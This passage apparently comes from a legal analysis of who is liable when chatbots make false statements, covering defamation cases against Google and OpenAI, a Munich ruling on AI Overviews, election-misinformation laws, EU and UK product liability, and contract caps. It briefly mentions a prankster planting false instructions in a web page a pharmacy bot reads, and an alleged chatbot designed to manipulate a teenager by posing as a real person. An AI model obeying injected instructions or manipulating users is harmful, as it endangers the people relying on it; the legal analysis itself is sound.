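The general warning is worth having, but it gives a sponsor little protection when the bot speaks about the sponsor's own prices, rules or staff. A specific instruction to the bot would probably protect the sponsor better. If the bot answered every refund question with "I can't confirm refund terms" and a link to the refund page, a customer who relied on a guess would have a weak case, mainly because the bot would have made no false statement.

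### Voters as customers

These consumer protections apply only to trade. The CMA's guidance is for businesses dealing with customers. The FTC can act against deception in commerce, but its powers cover corporations only if they operate for their own or their members' profit, which leaves out most political committees. Britain's advertising code expressly exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters.

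Fundraising is the most likely exception, because it involves payments. In 2021 the attorneys general of Minnesota and three other states began to investigate WinRed, which processes donations for Republican candidates, over web forms with a box for recurring donations already ticked. WinRed sued to stop them, arguing that federal election law overrode state consumer law. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and let Minnesota's investigation go ahead. States could presumably also investigate a bot that misleads donors about refunds.

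Neither the conviction claim nor the text-voting claim involves a purchase or payment. A voter may well act on either, but not as a customer. Unlike a shop whose bot misstates its refund period, a campaign whose bot misstates how to vote does not risk a fine under consumer law.

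## False claims about other people and about elections

Contract and consumer law offer no remedy to the opponent whom the Senate campaign's bot called a convicted fraudster, because the opponent bought nothing and relied on nothing. Defamation law offers one, because it protects people from damaging falsehoods told to others. But an American politician who sues for defamation must also prove that the speaker had a certain state of mind, and the campaign can answer that nobody there had ever thought of the sentence its bot wrote.

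### What the opponent must prove

In its 2026 ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a lawsuit over Google's AI products, the Delaware Superior Court lists five elements of defamation. The conviction claim seems to meet all five.

| Element | The conviction claim |
|---|---|
| A statement of a defamatory character | It accuses the opponent of a crime |
| Publication to a third party | One voter's phone is enough |
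| Reference to the plaintiff | The text names the opponent |
| The third party's understanding that it is defamatory | Any voter knows what a fraud conviction means |
| Injury | Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for some accusations, traditionally including crimes; Tennessee wants evidence of harm, such as humiliation or emotional distress |

On matters of public concern, the plaintiff must also prove that the statement is false, which is easy here because court records would show no conviction.

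Publication can be harder to prove against a chatbot company, because outsiders can't see who asked what. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements, including one that he had been convicted of assault in 2001. He said two people, whom he didn't name, had asked him about such claims. He also cited the chatbot's own output that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that most of his complaint depends on the chatbot being unreliable. Judge Meghan Adams accepted the figure because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage needs to show only that his claim is possible. The campaign's opponent would have much better evidence, because the campaign's log records each recipient and the exact words.

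### Actual malice

The last requirement is fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, but a public figure has to prove *actual malice* by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court defined this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was. Despite the name, hostility towards the plaintiff is neither necessary nor sufficient. Under a 1968 decision, a speaker is reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to check is not enough. The rule covers candidates, and in 1971 the Court applied it to a newspaper column that had called a Senate candidate a former bootlegger.

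The facts of *Sullivan* resemble the campaign's situation. The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that misstated, among other things, how many times the police had arrested him. Stories in the paper's own files contradicted some of the advertisement. The Court refused to treat the files as proof of knowledge, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had the guilty state of mind. By the same reasoning, the accurate documents in the campaign's folder don't prove that anyone at the campaign knew the conviction claim was false. Even a filter log that marked the sentence as unsupported would prove little if nobody had read it. Mukherjee and Chang would count such a log as evidence of foresight, but that idea is hard to fit into the *Sullivan* rule.

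If a staffer had invented the conviction, her own knowledge would have been enough. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper publisher in a closely related type of case, where a reporter had described the mood of a widow he had not seen on his visit. The publisher was liable because the reporter was its employee, even though nobody had shown that his editors knew the description was false. A model has no knowledge that the law could attribute to its sponsor in this way, so a campaign that replaces its writers with a bot is better protected against suits over invented stories. Schneier and Sanders (2026) object to this kind of advantage in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, asking why a company would hire human writers if using AI excused it from responsibility for the same mistakes.

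Their objection is strong for pure inventions but weaker for honest mistakes. The conviction claim came from mixing up two accurate documents. A tired staffer who made the same mistake would only have been careless, and the opponent would have lost that case too.

To win, the opponent therefore has to identify someone at the campaign who knew enough. The campaign's general awareness that models invent facts, its response to a complaint, or the instructions it wrote might show this.

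### Knowing that models invent things

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, tried the general argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open links, but after two more tries it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

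The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the judge gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not prove fault, and he could not recover damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

The reasoning about Riehl would seldom help a campaign. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and had just read that the program couldn't open the document. A voter who gets a text in a candidate's voice has much less reason to doubt it, especially when it is about the candidate's opponent. The test in Delaware is whether a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, even if the recipient didn't believe it.

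The reasoning about fault is more useful to sponsors. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released ChatGPT knowing that it hallucinates. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, since anyone who ran a language model would be liable for its mistakes, however careful they were. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that, to show actual malice, Walters needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false.

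In the audit of company chatbots described earlier, about 17% of replies were wrong, so any single reply was far more likely to be right. A sponsor who knows only the overall error rate therefore doesn't know that a particular sentence is probably false. But a sponsor may know more than that. Suppose the campaign's testers ask the bot 20 times about the opponent's legal troubles, and it invents a conviction 12 times. A manager who reads that result and launches the bot anyway expects that the next answer on the subject will probably be false. *Walters* doesn't protect that manager, although a campaign that never tested the bot is less exposed to liability under the actual malice rule than one that tested it and ignored the results.

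If the bot had instead attributed the fraud conviction to the firm's bookkeeper, a private person, the bookkeeper would need to prove only negligence, and skipping the tests would count against the campaign. Walters also failed to prove negligence, partly because he presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts industry-leading. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets its own industry standard, which could put smaller firms at a disadvantage. A campaign using a new vendor would find it harder to prove that its precautions were among the best available.

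### Ignoring a complaint

Starbuck had a stronger argument, because he had complained to Google. In December 2023 he posted on X that its chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company and its chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He alleges in his lawsuit that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the suit date from 14 August or later.

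Judge Adams denied Google's request to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. She reasoned that the letters might have described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the chatbot's output, and that those people might have failed to act when they could have. She could not rule out that the legal department was among them, since managing such a product is a team effort. Google did not invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for other people's content.

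The ruling only lets the case go forward. Nobody had shown the judge the letters, and at trial Starbuck would have to produce clear and convincing evidence of what particular people at Google knew. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026) had already advised plaintiffs to look for repeated errors, prior notice and a failure to correct them. The case will therefore test a strategy that other plaintiffs are likely to copy.

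In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the newspaper's refusal to retract the advertisement was not enough to prove actual malice, which seems to favour Google. But the paper had already published the advertisement when it refused, and courts look at the speaker's state of mind at the time of publication. A chatbot can produce the false statement again for the next person who asks, and that publication would come after the complaint.

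A campaign is more exposed to this argument than Google, because it is small and it is easy to tell who is in charge. Suppose the opponent's lawyer writes to the campaign manager on Monday and encloses a court clerk's certificate that there is no conviction. The manager reads the letter and leaves the bot running, and on Wednesday it texts 40 more voters about the conviction. The manager did not know those 40 texts would go out, but knew the claim was false and that the bot had been making it. That comes close to the knowledge the Georgia judge found missing in *Walters*.

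A denial without the certificate might not be enough. A federal appeals court observed in 1977 that denials are common in political quarrels and don't by themselves alert a publisher to a mistake. Even then, the manager could check the opponent's record in a few minutes. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a candidate for judge against an Ohio newspaper that had deliberately avoided the evidence most likely to show that its story was false. A manager who responds to the letter by telling staff to stop reading the logs runs a similar risk.

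Even if only the vendor can change the bot, a campaign manager who gets the opponent's letter can order the vendor to fix the bot or switch it off, so the campaign can hardly avoid responsibility by ignoring the letter. If only the vendor gets the letter, the opponent has a better case against the vendor than against the campaign.

### The instructions the sponsor wrote

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to damage people its executives disagree with. His evidence is again the chatbot's output, which included statements that its bias was engineered. This is very weak evidence, because a model generates statements about its own design the same way it generates statements about Starbuck, and a user can elicit many kinds of admissions with pointed questions. Google made the same argument. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but refused to dismiss it before Starbuck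 had a chance to obtain Google's documents.

An opponent who sues a campaign over its bot's false claim can ask the court to order the campaign or its vendor to hand over the system prompt, so the case doesn't depend on a confession. If whoever wrote it instructed the bot to mention the opponent's fraud conviction, that person either believed the conviction was real or was lying. If the instruction was only to attack the opponent's honesty whenever possible, the campaign had a motive for the falsehood. Courts accept motive as one piece of circumstantial evidence, but campaigns attack each other's honesty all the time, and most don't expect their bots to invent crimes.

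Judge Adams also noted the allegation that the chatbot had fabricated its sources. Courts have accepted fabricated sources as evidence of malice, which makes sense for human writers because they know when they have made something up. A model's fabrications don't show that any person knew of them, so they are useful evidence only if somebody saw the fake sources and did nothing.

### The Munich ruling

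Claimants in Germany can get an injunction without proving fault, as in the Hamm case. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies had complained about the results of a search for one of their names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. It had confused the publishers with other firms, and the first source it cited didn't mention them.

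Google argued that it was only displaying what others had written. The court disagreed because the overview summarised the results in its own words, under its own headings, and asserted connections that did not appear in any of the linked pages. It treated the statements as Google's own because only Google could influence the algorithms behind the overview. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims.

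Google's lawyers also said that users know AI output can be wrong and can follow the links to check it. The judges accepted that users could check but held that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would have exposed it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which some people read without reading the article. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

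The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Google's duty to check began only with a complaint. Its interim injunction bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it does. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

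A campaign bot would probably fare even worse in Munich than Google's AI Overviews did, since it speaks in the campaign's name and usually shows no sources. Its political purpose would probably not help much, because German law gives little protection to false factual claims that harm someone's reputation, such as an invented conviction. The court gave Google's overview less weight as free expression because it came from an algorithm and mainly served Google's business. The second reason would not apply to a campaign trying to persuade voters, but that part of the ruling concerned opinions, not factual claims.

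The American opponent can't expect similar help, because US courts are very reluctant to order anyone to stop speaking before a trial has established that the statement is false, and by then the election will be over. Sending a letter with proof that the statement is false is cheaper than seeking a court order. It also supplies evidence that the recipient knew the statement was false, which a later claim for damages would need.

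### Telling voters they can vote by text

The text-voting claim defames nobody, but false statements about elections can be crimes. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1204* (2025) makes it a class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to 360 days in jail, to publish a false political advertisement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The amended law expressly covers text messages, phone calls and social media posts, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*. Anonymous texts had falsely told voters on the day of the 2024 primary that Julie Fedorchak, a candidate for Congress, had dropped out. Her former campaign manager, by then a state senator, amended the bill.

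Whoever sent the Fedorchak texts presumably knew that she was still running, but nobody at the Senate campaign chose to tell voters that they could vote by text. The mistake would mostly hurt the campaign's own supporters, which is good evidence that nobody intended it. A prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness instead and would have the same difficulty as Walters, since knowing that a bot sometimes errs is not the same as doubting this answer. It is also unclear whether a reply to one voter's question is a "political advertisement". The case would be much stronger if a county election official had warned the campaign and it had left the bot running.

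Even deliberate lies about voting can be hard to punish. In November 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter inviting Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number, and people did so from about 4,900 phone numbers. In 2023 a jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. If a campaign's bot made up the same instruction, conspiracy would be even harder to prove, because the campaign would not have agreed with anyone to spread it.

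Federal campaign law doesn't fill the gap. It bans two forms of fraudulent misrepresentation, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) describes in *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. In September 2024 the FEC decided not to write new rules for AI in campaign advertisements and instead issued an interpretation under which the ban is "technology neutral", in the wording reproduced by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents.

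A bot that posed as the opponent's campaign could therefore break the law if somebody intended the deception. Our bot spoke openly for the campaign that ran it, so the ban covers neither the conviction claim nor the text-voting claim. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wanted the FEC to apply the ban to deepfakes, conceded that the law has a "narrow reach". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, most FEC commissioners seemed to believe they lacked the authority to issue broader rules on AI.

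A voter who wanted to sue would have to show that she believed the text, that she would otherwise have voted, and that she learned the truth too late. Even then, negligent misrepresentation would not help her, because she would have lost a vote, not money. In the English case *Ashby v White* (1703), a cobbler won damages after an official refused his vote, although his preferred candidates had won. But that official had a legal duty to accept the vote, and a campaign has no such duty towards a voter who texts it a question. The losing candidate would have little more success challenging the result, since courts generally want proof that enough votes were affected to change it.

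### Why the fault standard is high

The Supreme Court based the actual malice rule on concerns about human critics. It wanted public debate to be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" and thought some false statements were inevitable in it. It reasoned that if critics of officials had to guarantee every fact, they would keep quiet about true things they could not afford to prove in court.

Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, asks whether the rule still means anything when a machine composed the statement. Fear of damages can still silence the sponsor, though not the model. If a campaign risked heavy damages for every mistake about an opponent, it would probably tell its bot not to discuss opponents at all, and voters would lose accurate criticism along with the false. That loss would matter, but less than in 1964, because the campaign could still publish criticism that a person had written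 and checked. This seems a good reason to treat text a model improvises differently from other political speech, but lower courts can't weaken the constitutional standard for public figures on their own.

British law takes the opposite approach for candidates. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, anyone who tries to affect an election by making a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct commits an offence, unless they can show that they believed it on reasonable grounds. In 2010 an election court removed Phil Woolas from Parliament for breaking this rule in his leaflets. If a British court treated a bot's words as the campaign's own statement, the campaign could not use the reasonable-belief defence for a sentence that nobody had read, because nobody could have believed it.

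American courts distrust laws against false political claims. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false advertising about ballot questions. The court feared that political opponents would file complaints to hurt each other, and it thought that people could answer false claims with true ones. Its rulings bind federal trial judges in North Dakota, whose law also covers ballot measures, so that part of the law looks vulnerable. Laws against false claims about voting procedures are safer. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not doubt states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. That statement may not extend to false instructions that a bot makes up, since they aren't intended to mislead anyone.

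Answering false claims with true ones works poorly when the false claims are made in private texts. The opponent can reply to a television advertisement the same evening, but the conviction claim appears only on one voter's phone and in the campaign's log. If the voter neither complains nor shares a screenshot, the opponent may never learn of it.

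## Product liability and the companies behind the model

Under contract, consumer and defamation law, a sponsor's liability for a bot's false reply depends on whether the reply counts as the sponsor's statement. Product liability law treats the bot as a thing somebody made and supplied, and the maker pays for the harm it causes, usually without proof of carelessness. The claimant needs a defective product, a kind of damage the law covers, and a causal link between the defect and the damage. Legislators and judges developed these rules for things like exploding bottles, and the rules don't cover most false statements.

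### The European Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write it into national law by the same date. Some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

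A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules, but the new ones can apply if an update changes it substantially enough to count as a new product.

The Directive now expressly treats software as a product, even when customers use it only through the cloud. But its preamble states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the content of e-books as an example. A chatbot is software that does little except supply information, so both statements seem to apply to it.

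The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about false information in a physical product in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended a wrap of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

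A sponsor would cite that decision. The injured person could answer that a journalist wrote the horseradish column, whereas the software produced the chatbot's sentence, so the error lies in how the product works. The preamble supports this by keeping manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The argument seems good for a generated reply but much weaker for a template that a person wrote and the bot quoted word for word, since that resembles the newspaper column. If courts accept this distinction, a company that replaces its bot's generated answers with fixed text would reduce both its errors and its exposure to strict liability.

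The claimant must then show a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. A shop's bot that gets refunds wrong works badly but isn't unsafe, whereas a pharmacy's bot that tells a customer to double her heart medicine is plainly unsafe. An accuracy warning would not help the pharmacy, because under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

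Most claims over false sentences fail on the next element, the kind of damage. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss is not enough. The table applies this list to the campaign's three false statements, as if the campaign were in Europe, and to the pharmacy's.

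| False reply | Harm | Covered damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Donations are refundable for 60 days | A donor loses $50 | No |
| A court has convicted the opponent of fraud | The opponent loses reputation and perhaps votes | No, unless it causes a medically recognised illness |
| Voters can cast their votes by text | A voter loses her vote | No |
| A customer should double her heart medicine | She ends up in hospital | Yes, including her lost income |

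The exception for the opponent is mostly theoretical. Any natural person can seek compensation, not only the bot's users, so a candidate who became clinically depressed because of the conviction claim could try. But he would have to persuade a court that a bot is unsafe because it insults politicians.

The pharmacy's customer could get evidence more easily than in an ordinary negligence case. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut these presumptions, and she still has to show that she took the extra dose because of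 the reply.

### When the sponsor becomes the manufacturer

The Directive's definition of a manufacturer can cover a sponsor that thinks of itself as only a user of somebody else's software. It includes anyone who develops a product, has one designed, or puts their own name or trademark on it in a way that presents them as its maker. If the bot in the Hamm case had injured a patient, the clinic would probably have counted as a manufacturer because it commissioned the bot, even though a vendor built it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) interprets the Directive the same way for firms that sell an AI agent under their own brand. They are liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

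A sponsor can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product that somebody else made. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. Adding a system prompt and a folder of documents to a general-purpose model would rarely qualify, since providers sell the models for that purpose. A pharmacy that retrained a general model to recommend doses might qualify if the provider had ruled out medical uses.

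None of this relieves the vendor or the model provider of liability. The vendor is a manufacturer because it develops the bot. The provider's model is arguably a component of the bot, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The injured customer can claim her whole loss from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. No contract term can limit what they owe her.

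The provider has one defence that the others lack. It is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its maker's instructions. A provider would say that everybody knows models sometimes invent facts, and that a pharmacy bot without a dose check is a badly designed bot built on a normal model. That seems right in many cases, but the argument is weaker if the model was given the correct dose and still stated a wrong one.

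For the sponsor to be liable, the product must also reach the market or enter service in the course of a commercial activity, though it can be free. According to the preamble, products made for publicly funded services have a business character, so a city's chatbot could fall within the Directive. A vendor that sells a chatbot to a political party certainly acts commercially, but it is much less clear whether the party does when it answers voters.

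Sponsors also can't argue under the Directive, as they might under English law, that a stranger's misuse broke the chain of causation. A third party's act doesn't reduce the liability of anyone who supplied a defective product. If a prankster hid false instructions in a web page that the pharmacy's bot reads, the pharmacy could not avoid liability by blaming him if an injured customer showed that the weakness was a defect.

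### A British pharmacy's website

An English customer with the same injury would probably have no strict liability claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it covers AI only when the AI is built into a physical product. Slaughter and May give household appliances as an example. If a smart pill dispenser gave her the wrong dose, she could claim without proving fault. If the same model recommended that dose on the pharmacy's website, she would need to prove negligence. If nobody had been careless, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the Taskforce (quoted by Freshfields), so she would bear the loss herself.

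A rule that depends on whether an AI system comes in a physical product is hard to defend. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, proposes counting AI systems as products even if a business supplies them only digitally. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and clearer rules for products that somebody has substantially modified. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, so the law looks unlikely to change before 2028. None of the Commission's key proposals would extend liability to lost money or damaged reputations.

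### Chatbots as products in the United States

American product liability is state law, and courts in most states won't use it to compensate someone who has only lost money. In those states, the donor couldn't recover the $50 this way either. The larger dispute is over whether a chatbot is a product.

The leading ruling came in a lawsuit over the death by suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that the makers had designed the app to manipulate users with a program that misrepresented itself as a real person. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's reply that strict liability covers only tangible goods, not software.

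On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead. She ruled that the Character.AI app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

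The distinction between expression and design is hard to apply to a false statement. The sentence "Double your dose" is expression, but the absence of a dose check is a design choice. A competent lawyer will always plead the design choice, and if a court accepts that argument every time, the distinction will have no effect.

Older cases about printed information show where a court might draw the line. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It thought that software that fails to produce its intended result might belong with the charts. A dosing bot resembles a chart, but a bot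 that chats about a candidate's record is much closer to the book.

The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling, so the case will not resolve the question. When the ruling came out, Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might be false hope for plaintiffs, though he also saw a risk that such suits would overrun the industry. Similar suits have followed, including one against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They also alleged defective design.

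Campaigns have a free speech defence that a pharmacy could hardly use. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations, and Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis of the point was cursory. A committee's text to voters about a Senate race is much easier to defend as speech than a fictional character's messages to a teenager.

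If the opponent pleaded the conviction claim as a design defect to avoid proving actual malice, he would probably fail. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to let the preacher Jerry Falwell get around that requirement by suing a magazine for emotional distress instead of libel, and a court would see this as the same manoeuvre.

Garcia's claim against Google matters more to the companies that supply the models. RAILS's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* lists as one of the case's main issues whether a language model's developer can be liable as a component maker. Under the usual American rule, component makers are liable for a defective component, or for a defective finished product if they played a substantial part in assembling it. Conway found Garcia's allegations of Google's involvement sufficient at that early stage. A provider that only sells access to its model,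 and never sees the finished bot, would have a better defence than one whose engineers helped build the bot.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The bill would treat a deployer (here, the sponsor) as a developer if the deployer substantially changed the system, and it would restrict developers' use of contract terms to limit their liability. A year later, senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but their main worry was cyberattacks by AI agents. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

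### Passing the loss up the chain

A sponsor that has paid a claimant will want its money back from the vendor or provider. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most of these disputes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the usual terms: warranties (promises about quality), indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) and limits on liability.

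Such terms tend to favour the company higher up the supply chain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped each company's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and neither company promised accurate output. Both offered to cover customers against copyright claims over the output, but that promise did not extend to libel. Firms that sell finished AI agents do much the same. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer.

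A liability cap of one year's fees can be far smaller than the loss. To illustrate with invented figures for the conviction claim, the campaign pays its vendor $40,000 a year, the vendor pays the model provider $3,000, and the opponent wins $500,000 from the campaign. If both contracts have this cap, the campaign can recover at most $40,000 from the vendor, and the vendor at most $3,000 from the model provider.

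| Company | Can recover at most | Ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | $40,000 from the vendor | $460,000 |
| Vendor | $3,000 from the provider | $37,000 |
| Model provider | – | $3,000 |

The campaign bears 92% of the loss even if the vendor was in breach and pays up to its cap. The caps don't bind the opponent, who signed none of these contracts. He could sue the vendor or the provider directly, but to prove a claim he would need evidence of what their own people knew.

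The law sets some limits on these terms. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a business's standard terms, and no business can exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. Under the Directive, a company that has compensated an injured person can seek a contribution from the others, but national law governs how much. The Directive also allows a small software firm to agree with the manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't seek a contribution from it. A start-up vendor could therefore sell a component to a large company and leave all the risk with that company.

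The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of the UK Parliament, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

If no contract covers the loss, the sponsor can try a negligence claim against the provider. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses, but that developers of applications may owe a duty if they know the specific context in which customers will use them. The vendor of a campaign texting bot fits the second description very well.

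This view probably does not protect a provider from liability for ordinary hallucinations, which the provider can foresee as well as the sponsor can. The provider's better arguments are that it warned its customers, that a customer could have checked the replies, and that English courts rarely make a company compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss.

Causation is also hard to prove when several companies contributed to the harm. Suppose the pharmacy left an old dosage sheet in the folder, the vendor omitted a dose check, and the model blended two drugs in one sentence. Each company could say its own mistake would have been harmless without the others. Mishcon de Reya explain that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not hold each careless party liable for a material contribution to the harm, as they already do in some industrial disease cases. That rule applies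 only where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm, so it would not apply if a dose check alone would have caught the error.

### Insurance

Insurance may not protect a campaign that could owe $460,000. An ordinary American liability policy often covers libel, under the heading of "personal and advertising injury", but normally excludes statements that the insured knew were false. The opponent can satisfy the actual malice rule by proving that the campaign manager knew the conviction claim was false and left the bot running, but the same proof may exclude the claim from cover. The policy is most useful when the opponent proves only recklessness, or when a private person such as the firm's bookkeeper sues for negligence.

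Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, issued optional wording for use from January 2026 that removes cover for injury arising out of generative AI. One version excludes only personal and advertising injury, the part of the policy that covers libel. A sponsor that renewed its policy in 2026 may unknowingly lack cover for the claim it is most likely to face.

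Specialist policies exist, but they may not pay for an ordinary hallucination. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched one through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. If a bot gave correct answers 95% of the time when the policy began and later only 85%, the policy could pay. If the bot is still correct 95% of the time and the conviction claim is among its errors, its performance has not dropped, so the policy may not pay. Insurers can price a drop in measured performance much more easily than a single sentence whose cost depends on whom it names.

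### Who should pay

The best argument for making the sponsor pay is that the sponsor can prevent the most common errors cheaply. It knows its refund rules, fares and doctors. It decides whether the bot discusses opponents, and it can have a person write the most important answers. The claimant also knows who the sponsor is but usually can't find out who supplied the model.

But only the provider can retrain a model that ignores a correct passage the software has given it, and one repair would help every customer. The Taskforce's approach gives providers little legal reason to retrain a model over harms for which they have contracted away liability, although competition for customers gives them a commercial one. Providers are also best able to pay damages, and they earn money from every bot that uses their models.

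Full liability would lead a sensible provider to raise its prices steeply or refuse political customers. If the $500,000 loss described earlier happened to one campaign in a hundred, the provider would have to collect $5,000 from each campaign to cover it, but each brings in $3,000 in fees. It would also be paying for mistakes it can't see, such as an outdated page in the sponsor's folder.

For personal injury, the Directive's solution seems the fairest. The victim can recover in full from any of the companies, which then divide the loss according to what each did wrong. But contracts can undo that division. Where a court finds that a component was defective, a contract that caps liability at a year's fees leaves most of the loss with whichever company the victim recovered from. For financial loss and harm to reputation, the sponsor should probably pay first, because the falsehood usually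 concerns its own affairs or a subject that it chose. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but they can still argue about comparative fault, which leaves room for dividing the loss among the companies.

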